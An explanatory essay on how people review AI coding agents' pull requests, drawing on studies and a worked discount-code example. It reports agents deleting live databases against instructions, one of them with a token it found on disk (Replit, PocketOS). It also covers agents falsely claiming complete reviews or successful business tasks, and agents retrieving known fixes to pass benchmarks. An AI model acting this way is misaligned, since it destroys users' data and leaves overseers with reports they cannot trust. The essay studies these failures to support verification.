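Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Only AI reviewers commented on another 22.7%, and people took part in the remaining 15.9%. (The paper's text gives 40.34% as the share of reviewed pull requests with both human and AI reviewers, but its counts, 4,034 of 12,975, make 31.1%.)

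The 15.9% could understate or overstate human scrutiny. A maintainer can read a diff carefully and merge it without writing anything, and the data can't distinguish this from merging it unread. But a person counts as taking part even if their only comment is "thanks" or an instruction to the agent to fix the formatting. Such instructions made up 28.4% of people's comments.

Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories, and their results don't support the conclusion that people neglect agents' work in particular.

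| | By agents (9,616) | By people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Pull requests where a person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed pull requests with only human reviewers | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that give an agent orders | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often in agents' pull requests and in others, but a larger share of their comments on agents' pull requests directed an agent. The comparison doesn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

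Review also takes up some of the time that agents save. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard University paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who found that developers produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests with AI. They found no statistically significant increase in finished software, which leaves room for a small one. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, or 49%. These days include waiting, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. But reviewers also wrote 35% more comments on each pull request. With 23% more pull requests, that makes about two thirds more comments in total:

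$$1.23 \times 1.35 \approx 1.66$$

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, and 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-generated ones became common in their projects. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. The researchers recruited participants through project histories and LinkedIn, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

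### An order for reading a diff

A reviewer with limited time can sensibly start with the intent of the change, then read the list of files, the tests, the risky code, and the remaining code, and finally look for anything that should have changed but didn't. This order is based on the ways agents fail, not on an experiment with reviewers.

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to let customers enter a discount code at the checkout. A code takes 10% off the order, and each customer can use it once. The agent opens a pull request with these changes, listed as lines added, lines removed and file name:

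```
$ git diff --numstat main...discount-codes
6    0   README.md
20   4   checkout.py
58   0   discounts.py
12   0   migrations/014_codes.sql
1    0   requirements.txt
2    2   tests/test_checkout.py
71   0   tests/test_discounts.py
```

The reviewer starts with the original request and notes what the finished change must do. She reads the agent's description later, as a list of claims to check. If she read it first, a fluent account of six finished features might make her forget that the request included a seventh. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people surveyed already rely less on agents' descriptions. Working out intent from the description is their most time-consuming activity when they review a colleague's pull request, but it ranks fourth for AI-generated pull requests, behind difficult logic, tests and the surrounding code.

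The file list takes a few seconds to read and may save an hour. Most of these files are what the reviewer would expect, but `requirements.txt` means the agent has added a package, and she should find out why a simple discount needs one. If the list had included login system files, she could have sent the pull request back without reading further.

She reads the tests before the code because they are usually simpler and show what the author thought the program should do. One of the changes in `test_checkout.py` is this:

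```
-    assert total(cart) == 2400
+    assert total(cart) == 2160
```

The cart in this test has no discount code, so its total should still be 2,400 cents. The new value is exactly 10% lower, which suggests that the program now gives everyone the discount. If the reviewer had looked only at the CI result, she would have seen a pass.

Next she reads the code where a mistake would cost the most, while her attention is fresh. Here that means the database change and the code that takes payments:

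```
if not already_used(code, customer):
    charge(customer, price * 90 // 100)
    mark_used(code, customer)
```

If a customer places two orders at the same moment, both can pass the check on the first line before either reaches the last, and the customer gets the discount twice. The agent's tests can't catch this because they place one order at a time. The program needs to claim the discount code in the database before it charges the customer, under a rule that allows only one claim.

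Reviewers read the remaining code more quickly, mainly to look for needless complexity. In this example, `discounts.py` contains its own function for rounding prices, although `pricing.py` already has one. Of the 158 survey respondents who found AI-generated pull requests harder to approve, 27.2% gave reasons such as duplicated or overcomplicated code.

She now knows the change well enough to look for what it lacks. She goes back to her notes and searches the repository for other places that calculate an order's total. She finds one in `invoice.py`, which isn't in the diff, so customers would pay the reduced price and receive an invoice for the full one. The most common complaint from those 158 respondents (40.5%) was that generated code misses this sort of project context.

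Reviewers also check code in ways other than reading it. In the survey, 65.0% said they run or inspect the tests to verify difficult logic in AI-generated code, compared with 52.1% for human-written code. 20.5% said they rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it, compared with 11.1% for human-written code.

### Smaller changes and closer review for risky ones

A reviewer can hold a small change in her head and compare all its parts. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex, but labeling the author as a person or an AI made no clear difference. In the survey, 51.0% of respondents put off very large AI-generated pull requests that the submitter hasn't split up.

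The agent could split the discount into three pull requests, one for the database, one for the calculation and one for the checkout. Each should pass the tests on its own. But none of the three diffs would show the mistake in `invoice.py`, so someone would still have to check the whole feature against the request.

Teams can also review some changes more closely than others. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents which changes they would probably accept without further explanation if CI had passed.

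| Type of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs in parallel | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

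The gap is largest for refactoring, plausibly because a refactor should preserve behaviour on every input and CI tests only some of them. For security changes, reviewers want an explanation whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked about additional *human* explanation, which the first question didn't.

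A team that uses such a list should sort changes by their files and contents, because the agent chooses the label and may call a pull request "cleanup" even though it contains a database change. In the tests category, new tests for existing behaviour are fairly safe, but the altered total in `test_checkout.py` deserves as much attention as the payment code.

### A responsible person and evidence that others can check

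When code looks odd, a reviewer can ask an agent why it wrote it that way, as they would ask a colleague, but the agent's answer is more generated text. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, but when the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, it replied that it couldn't create one.

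Many reviewers therefore want to know who will answer for the change. In the survey, 29.3% would stop reviewing an AI-generated pull request if its ownership was unclear, twice the share for human-written ones (14.6%). For AI-generated code, 33.9% wanted a statement from someone who could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human-written code. Respondents were no more likely to want a named maintenance owner for AI-generated code, so they seem to care about whether the person understands the change. A statement doesn't prove that understanding, but a reviewer can test it by asking, for example, what happens if a customer uses the same code in two browser windows.

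The person who submits a change can save the reviewer work by attaching evidence. For a bug fix, this might be a new test, the command that runs it, the commit where it fails and the commit where it passes. Survey respondents suggested different evidence for different risks. One would require a database change to come with the query plan, the size of the sample table and a note on how to undo the change. Another would ask for screen reader output with any accessibility change. Pasted output could be old or invented, so the reviewer should be able to repeat at least the most important checks.

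Such evidence doesn't convince everyone. When Rahman and colleagues asked what most often persuades people to approve a change, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human-written code, but only 23.8% did for AI-generated code. The share who relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. If they couldn't verify one part in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-generated change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These are survey answers, and people may act differently when many pull requests are waiting.

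### Written policies

Some projects have turned these expectations into rules. Rahman and colleagues summarize a study by Hora and Robbes, which found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those with policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A later analysis of 281 policies found a similar pattern.

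The Linux kernel's guidelines follow the majority approach of allowing AI tools but having a person certify the contribution. Other projects restrict or refuse AI-generated code because of doubts about its origin, quality or accountability. A ban saves reviewers from judging each case, but it turns away good patches, and maintainers often can't tell whether a contributor has followed it.

Some rules are much easier to enforce than others. A program can reject a pull request that exceeds a size limit or lacks tests, and it can count how many a contributor has open. A disclosure rule depends on the contributor's honesty. If a policy requires a person to understand the change, a reviewer has to ask questions to check that someone does.

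In a third of the usable answers to the survey's question about new team rules, respondents wanted evidence suited to the type of change, and in 17.5% they wanted limits on the volume of AI submissions. Such limits can shut out newcomers, whose first contributions may look like careless AI output. Most respondents (80.8%) would give a suspected low-effort submission from a newcomer special handling, and they generally preferred to set conditions rather than close it automatically.

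### What do AI reviewers contribute?

An AI reviewer reads a diff when a pull request opens, often within minutes, and comments on particular lines. Zhong and colleagues compared AI and human review comments in 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' opening comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did this too, but they also asked about tests, pointed to project conventions and tried to understand the author's reasoning. Attempts to understand the reasoning made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code. About 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers opened had no further comments.

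GitHub lets a reviewer propose replacement code that the author can accept with a click. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed the line to something closer to the proposed code and the change stayed in the merged version.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adoption rate | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
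| Not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

The bottom two rows are calculated from the rates. AI reviewers made about as many adopted suggestions as people did, but more than six times as many that developers didn't adopt. Whether AI review is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad suggestion and how much the good ones matter. Among suggestions about defects, developers adopted about 5,500 from AI reviewers and about 330 from people. This comparison overstates the AI reviewers' advantage, because people may describe a defect in words without supplying replacement code.

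A low adoption rate doesn't mean that the other suggestions were all wrong. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions to which someone had replied:

- In 28.7% of cases, the suggested code was wrong or would have broken something.
- In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in another way, so the comment had been useful.
- In 16.4%, the change was unnecessary or the code already handled the problem.
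- In 11.2%, someone replied that the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no commit that fixed it.

Most of the rest were matters of preference or work that developers had postponed. The 11.2% are small phantom changes made during the review. A reviewer should check the new commit before closing a comment that was answered with "fixed". These percentages may not hold for the many AI suggestions that nobody answered.

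Some differences between people and AI reviewers depend on the product. In a comparison of seven products, 99% of Cursor's comments reported defects, usually without proposing a fix, while the other six products mostly suggested improvements. A team that wants only bug reports can choose or configure a tool accordingly.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 agent pull requests on which only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had. This difference doesn't show that automated reviews cause rejections. Maintainers may not bother to comment on a pull request they don't want, leaving only the automated reviewer's comments. A reviewer that correctly finds serious bugs would also lower the merge rate.

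They suggest that irrelevant comments contributed to the rejections. In 59 of the 98 pull requests that maintainers closed without merging, at most 30% of the automated comments concerned serious matters such as crashes, security or design. But they didn't report the same figure for the 127 that maintainers merged, so we can't tell whether the rejected ones had noisier reviews. The automated reviewers also included conventional tools. The most frequent, in 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security bot, which posts the results of code scans.

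### When an AI reviews an AI's code

When an AI product reviews an agent's pull request, it is often the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent pull requests in public GitHub data from January 2024 to April 2026. An AI product reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 208,145 of those, the same product had written the code, and 166,442 of these were Copilot reviewing Copilot. Zhong and colleagues also found the same agent as both author and reviewer in 872 of 928 conversations.

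There is little sign that the products automatically approve their own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other agents. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own, while OpenAI's Codex showed almost no difference. But the pull requests differed, and a reviewer can leave many comments about style and still miss a bug.

In self-review, the reviewer may share the author's mistakes. Suppose a model writes `round(tax)` to turn a tax of 2.5 cents into 3. Python returns 2, because `round` doesn't always round a half up. A reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistake about `round` and miss the bug. The two may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also cite research suggesting that models asked to judge text may favour text that resembles their own.

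An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 100 changes, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of mistakes. If its misses have nothing to do with the reasons for the agent's mistakes, 20 faulty changes get through. Now suppose that 40 of the mistakes come from beliefs that the reviewer shares, so it misses all of those and 20% of the other 60:

$$40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 52$$

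A second review by the same model would help little. Even if it caught 80% of the remaining mistakes that don't come from shared beliefs, about 42 faulty changes would still get through. A reviewer without those beliefs would do much better, but a model from another company may share them, because companies train their models on much of the same public code and two products may run the same model under different names.

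Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't measure shared errors, because public data rarely shows which model a product used and doesn't list the bugs in each pull request. They propose planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model and an unrelated one. Truthgate offers a little evidence against shared errors, since its AI judge caught every gamed solution even though the same model had written most of them. But gaming may well be easier for a model to recognize in its own work than a mistake based on a false belief, which it has no reason to recheck.

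Until someone runs such an experiment, it is safest to treat an AI reviewer's approval as weak evidence and its complaints as leads to check. A complaint can become strong evidence if the reviewer supplies a test that fails on the agent's commit, because anyone can run the test to see whether the complaint is right. An approval is harder to confirm because the review doesn't show which bugs the reviewer missed. If the reviewer gets the original request and the diff but not the author's explanation, it has to work out for itself what the code does. A reviewer that looks for problems nobody asked about can make the code worse, as the reviewing model did when its question led an agent to add an unwanted method to astropy.

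### Does a person have to read every line?

Some developers hold that a person should read every line before it reaches the main branch. Their best argument is that tests, descriptions and AI reviews can all miss the same mistake, especially if models produced all three. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Reading also spreads knowledge of the program, and when the checkout fails, somebody has to understand the discount code well enough to repair it. Rahman and colleagues warn of a growing debt if teams merge code that nobody can explain, although their survey didn't track merged code to see whether this happens.

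The opposing view is that people should read the specification and the test evidence, and leave most of the code to programs. Its supporters can point to the volume of code. If five agents each produce 600 changed lines a day, one person reading 400 lines an hour needs seven and a half hours a day to review them. Tired readers also miss things. Someone comparing the two versions of Bun could easily have missed the faulty `debug_assert!` line.

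Current practice doesn't settle whether a person should read every line of an agent's diff. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues compared agents with people, only 30.8% of the human-written pull requests showed any human participation in the review. Some people may have read the code without commenting, but a rule that someone must read every line would probably still be new for many projects. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Qodo reported that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. This figure shows less about the effect of AI review than it seems to, because many of those pull requests would have received no comments anyway and Qodo sells AI review.

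How to review a diff depends largely on whether the team has a check that the agent didn't write and that would fail if the code were wrong. Bun's port had one in the old test suite, and the shop's rename has one in the old program. People can then reasonably spend their time on how good the check is and what it doesn't cover. The discount codes have no earlier version to compare with. The agent wrote the new tests, and none of them places two orders at once. The request didn't mention simultaneous orders either, so someone who read only the specification and the test results would have had no warning of the problem. Someone who read the three payment lines carefully might have seen it.

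The harm a mistake could do matters as well. A person should read the payment code and the database change in full, since a double discount loses money and a faulty database change may destroy data. An error in the six new lines of the README would do little harm, and anyone could correct it later. If a team leaves some lines unread, the reviewer can say so in her approval and list the commit hash and the files she read, so that her colleagues don't mistake an approval of the payment code for an approval of the whole diff.

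## What can a diff not verify?

The discount-code diff doesn't show whether the shop's live database has the new table. The diff includes `migrations/014_codes.sql`, a file of instructions for creating the table, but somebody has to run those instructions on the database, and Git doesn't track the database. A reviewer also needs a record other than the diff to check any other claim about something outside the tracked files, such as a deployment, a review, the origin of a fix or the speed of a program.

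### Side effects

An agent with the right credentials can write to databases, deploy programs, send messages and change cloud service settings. It can do all of this without changing a tracked file, so a clean `git status` doesn't show that the agent did nothing.

In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

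In a post on 19 July, Lemkin said the agent had then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, quotes the post. The Stack points out that Replit's guide described a rollback as undoing database changes. The guide also described it as affecting the development environment, so a reader couldn't be sure that it would restore a live database.

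The agent also admitted that it had ignored instructions, and said that it had panicked. That explanation deserves no more trust than its claim about the rollback. Someone had to count the records in the database to find out what was missing, then try restoring the missing records, preferably into a separate copy, to find out whether they were recoverable. Nolan reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

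A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. According to *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (Ticong, 2026), the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

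These details come mainly from Crane, but Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting provider, Railway, confirms that the agent used a long-lived token it had found on disk. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

No diff of the PocketOS code could have revealed the deletion, because it consisted of one request to another company's server. The provider's log can show which token made each request and when, and the agent can't edit that log, though it could edit a transcript on the developer's machine. A team can also reduce what it has to check by limiting the agent's access. If the only token the agent can get is limited to reading the staging database, nobody has to check whether the agent deleted the live database.

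For the shop's discount table, the developer can ask the live database directly, using an account that can only read. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, this query prints the table's name if the table exists and a blank line if it doesn't:

```
$ psql "$LIVE_DB" -Atc "SELECT to_regclass('discount_codes')"
discount_codes
```

She should then compare the table's columns with those in the migration file. Many web frameworks keep a list of the migrations that have run, but the list is weaker evidence. Django, for example, has an option that marks a migration as done without running it.

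Other side effects need other records:

- For a deployment, the running program can report the commit from which someone built it. If the shop runs on several servers, she has to ask each of them, because one may still have the old version.
- For messages, the mail service's log lists the recipients and any failed deliveries. A diff might contain the text of an email to customers, but it can't show that anyone received it.
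- For cloud settings, the developer can export the settings before and after the agent's work and compare them. Some teams describe their settings in files for a tool such as Terraform, whose `plan` command compares those files with the real settings. It doesn't cover anything that the files leave out.

### Reported success in business software

An agent can also make a change that the database accepts but the business doesn't want. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) studied this in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* using Odoo, a program that companies use to manage their orders, stock, purchases and staff records. They filled it with a fictional company's data and gave agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks to complete and rules to follow. The agents wrote and ran their own scripts for each task. A separate program then compared the database with a description of the correct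 final state.

In one task, a customer wanted 40 office chairs within seven days and had a budget of $12,000. The company had to keep a gross margin of at least 25%, so on a sale of $12,000 the chairs could cost it no more than $9,000. Suppose an agent buys parts for $9,600. The margin is then

$$\frac{12{,}000 - 9{,}600}{12{,}000} = 20\%$$

and the order breaks the rule. Odoo could accept every step without an error message, and the agent could truthfully report that it had confirmed the order.

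On ten easy tasks, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80%. Results got worse as Ivanov and colleagues added more decisions and constraints, but the agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong, though they give no exact count. They think the agent treats a script that runs as proof that it has done the task, because a faulty script produces an error and a broken business rule usually doesn't. They didn't test this explanation, and they used only 20 scenarios and two models from 2025.

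Some of the errors would have been visible in the agent's scripts. One rule allowed purchases only from American vendors. The database had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent's script searched vendor names for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". A reviewer could have spotted this if the agent had saved the script in the repository, but such scripts are often temporary.

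In another case, reading the code would have helped less. The agent had to write off some water-damaged circuit boards, and it assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge. When its script found no storage location called "fridge", the agent concluded that someone had already discarded the boards. The script did what the agent intended, and only the stock records showed that the boards were in the warehouse with everything else.

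A company rarely has a complete description of the correct final state, but it can turn individual rules into database queries before the agent starts. For the vendor rule, a query could list every new purchase order whose vendor's country isn't the United States. If the country field is accurate, an empty list would support the agent's claim, whatever method its script used.

### Work that leaves no edit

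A diff can't verify that an agent reviewed code, because reading files doesn't change them. If an agent reports, "I reviewed every file and found no bugs," the repository is the same whether it read every file or opened three and stopped. If the agent saves a written review, the diff proves only that the text exists.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exaggerate this kind of work. Each of its five tasks required an agent to go through a collection of files: a security audit, a review of cloud configuration, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan based on a team's backlog. Every collection fit in each model's context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to report how they had scoped their review.

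The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each task, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, which left 1,140 runs. A program then searched the tool results for lines that appeared in only one file of the collection. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines reached the agent or a subagent (another agent that it gives part of the work to). A file name or command alone wasn't enough, because a search can run on a file and return nothing from it.

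If an agent missed files, an AI judge compared its final message and any saved review with the list of files it had touched. A second judge decided whether the agent had reported the one to four defects that the researchers had planted in each collection.

| Result | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Missed files and disclosed the gap | 152 (13.3%) | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
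| Missed files and didn't mention the gap | 213 (18.7%) | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading. This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. In its 82 incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review 8 times and didn't mention the gap 54 times.

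The coverage measure counts a file as read even if the agent read only one line of it, so it can overstate how much the agent read. Among runs that covered every file by this measure, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. This helps explain why even the runs that covered every file missed about a third of the defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in the tool results, compared with 1.8% when any of those lines were missing.

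Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. This ratio combines five tasks of different difficulty, so the skipped files may not explain all of it. The agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, partly because many were reviewing the proofs, where defects were hard to find. But their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

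In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the share of runs that touched every file, but of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83–100% were misleading, depending on the model. Using subagents also makes checking harder, because the developer needs the subagents' transcripts too.

The 67.9% isn't an estimate for ordinary reviews. The researchers chose large collections with scattered defects because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

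A developer can make the same kind of check on a smaller scale. Suppose she goes through the transcript and saves a sorted list of the files whose contents appear in the tool results as `read.txt`. She can then compare it with the list of Python files in the repository:

```
$ git ls-files '*.py' | sort > all.txt
$ comm -23 all.txt read.txt
admin.py
reports.py
```

The `comm` command prints names found only in the first list, so the agent never saw the contents of these two files. An empty result would show that the agent received something from every file, but not that it noticed the bugs. To test that, she could plant a bug in a copy of the shop and ask for the same review. If the agent missed the bug, she would have good reason to distrust the review, but finding it would only modestly support the review.

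### How the agent found a fix

A diff doesn't record how an agent arrived at its code. Suppose a colleague has already corrected the shop's missing tax on another branch, with this line:

```
    return item.net_price * 120 // 100
```

An agent might work out the same line from the failing test, or find the colleague's commit with `git log --all` and copy it. The file can be identical either way, and the agent's commit doesn't show whether the line was copied.

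Comparing the two fixes can raise a suspicion of copying but seldom shows whether the agent copied. There are few sensible ways to add a 20% tax, so a match on one line is weak evidence. A match on sixty lines, with the same variable names and comments, would be strong evidence. But an agent can also copy the idea and write the code differently, and then the text won't match.

In ordinary work, copying a colleague's fix is often the right thing to do. The fix's origin matters if it comes from a project with an incompatible licence, or if someone wants to know what the agent can do by itself. The second case applies to benchmarks, because many of their tasks come from real bugs that developers fixed long ago. The test environment starts from the commit before the fix, but it may also contain the later history, including the fix.

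*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The researchers had deliberately left the repository's full history in place. The bug description mentioned that an earlier problem, issue 56, had returned. The agent searched the history for that number, found a commit with the change it needed, and followed it almost line for line. Its patch passed every test. The researchers consider the search reasonable, since a human developer would have done the same, but it meant the test didn't measure whether the agent could find the fix unaided.

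In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of later repository history by running each model on all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, both in the official environment and in a copy without that history. Neither environment had internet access. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a similar test at Cursor that removed the history and blocked most internet access.

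| Study | Model | Score with access | Score without access | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues (history) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |
| | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Jain (history and internet) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

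The scores of most other models that Gupta and colleagues tested hardly changed. They also searched the transcripts of solved tasks and found that the agent had displayed the exact commit with the fix in 4.67% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.33% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because an agent can also see a fix through other commands or in a neighbouring commit. GPT-5.4's share is larger than the drop in its score, so it could presumably have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

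Instructions make a large difference. Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8% when the researchers told it to inspect a file's history before editing it, which is good advice in normal work. It scored 49.7% without the later history.

Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. The internet was the main source, in 57% of all runs, while Git history accounted for 9%. Since the agent passed 87.1% of the tasks, it passed about 55% with a retrieved fix:

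$$0.63 \times 87.1\% \approx 55\%$$

But the agent's score fell by only 14.1 points without access. Even if all the lost passes were among those 55%, the agent could still solve about three quarters of them unaided. So retrieving a fix doesn't show that the agent couldn't do the work itself, and part of the drop may have another cause, such as losing access to ordinary documentation.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points in one study and less than one point in the other. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Datacurve, a company that publishes a competing benchmark, attributed about 25% of the same model's passes to fixes in the history.

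To establish how an agent found a solution, a reviewer needs the complete transcript or an environment where the agent couldn't have reached the existing fix. The research organization Epoch AI creates such an environment by blocking network access and removing all history after the date of the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Deleting the later branches isn't enough, because Git may keep their commits for some time. Cursor deletes the `.git` directory, starts a new repository with a single commit, and restores the history only for scoring.

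### Files that a diff shows badly

A diff shows little about files that don't consist of readable lines. If an agent replaces the shop's logo, Git prints this:

```
Binary files a/logo.png and b/logo.png differ
```

The reviewer has to open both images. Git also leaves out the changed lines of any text file that the project's `.gitattributes` file marks as binary, and an agent can edit `.gitattributes`. Running `git diff --text` shows those lines anyway.

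Trained models are often too large for Git, so many projects store them elsewhere and keep a small pointer file in the repository. After retraining, the diff might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
-oid sha256:4d7a09c2
-size 418822144
+oid sha256:91c0be57
+size 418830336
```

When a diff changes the reference to a model file, it proves that the project now refers to a different file. It doesn't show what data the model was trained on or whether the model improved. If the agent reports that accuracy rose from 81% to 84%, someone has to run both versions on the same test data, which the agent mustn't have used for training. The size of the test matters too, because on 200 examples that gain would be only six more correct answers.

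Generated code has the opposite problem, because a diff can show thousands of readable lines that nobody will read. It is better to review the source from which the generator works, run the generator again in a clean copy, and see whether the result matches:

```
$ make generate
$ git diff --exit-code
```

The second command prints nothing and returns 0 if the tracked files match. If they don't, the agent may have edited the generated files by hand or used another version of the generator. The reviewer also needs to check that `make generate` still runs the real generator and that it hasn't created any untracked files.

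A diff can show how a data file changed, but not always whether the change was correct. Suppose an agent cleans a table of 50,000 orders and reports that it removed 300 duplicates. A diff can confirm that 300 lines are gone, but two identical lines might be duplicates or separate orders for the same book. A reviewer can settle which they were by checking the original table, the script that selected the lines and the payment records.

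The same applies to a chart, whose image could be out of date or come from the wrong column. The reviewer can redraw it from a named data file and compare a few values. Jupyter notebooks, which keep code and its results in one document, need this check too, because a saved result may come from an earlier version of the code or the agent may have typed it in.

For files that Git ignores, there is no diff to read at all, so the developer needs checksums from before and after the session.

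### Behaviour in use

Some properties depend on conditions that neither the diff nor the tests contain. Suppose the agent reports that the shop's new search page is fast, and a single request does take only 50 milliseconds. If the server can handle four requests at once, its limit is

$$\frac{4}{0.05\ \text{seconds}} = 80\ \text{requests per second}$$

At 100 requests per second, the queue grows by 20 requests each second. After a minute, 1,200 are waiting, and a new customer waits about 15 seconds. A load test would reveal this by sending requests at the expected rate to a copy of the shop with a realistic amount of data. The result holds only for the commit, machine and pattern of requests tested.

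Security is harder to establish because attackers choose the conditions. Le and colleagues asked agents to fix 112 old security bugs from 84 projects. They checked each patch against an input known to trigger the bug and against tests, hidden from the agents, that the original developers had added with their own fix. With Claude Opus 4.7, 90.2% of the patches stopped the known input from causing a crash, but only 60.7% passed the developers' tests. About a third of the patches that seemed to work failed those tests.

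One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated an empty list as text. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting any such call unless both limits are text. This would look like a sensible safety check in a diff, and it passes PHP's existing tests. But the patch would also reject calls that mix a number and text, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP allows.

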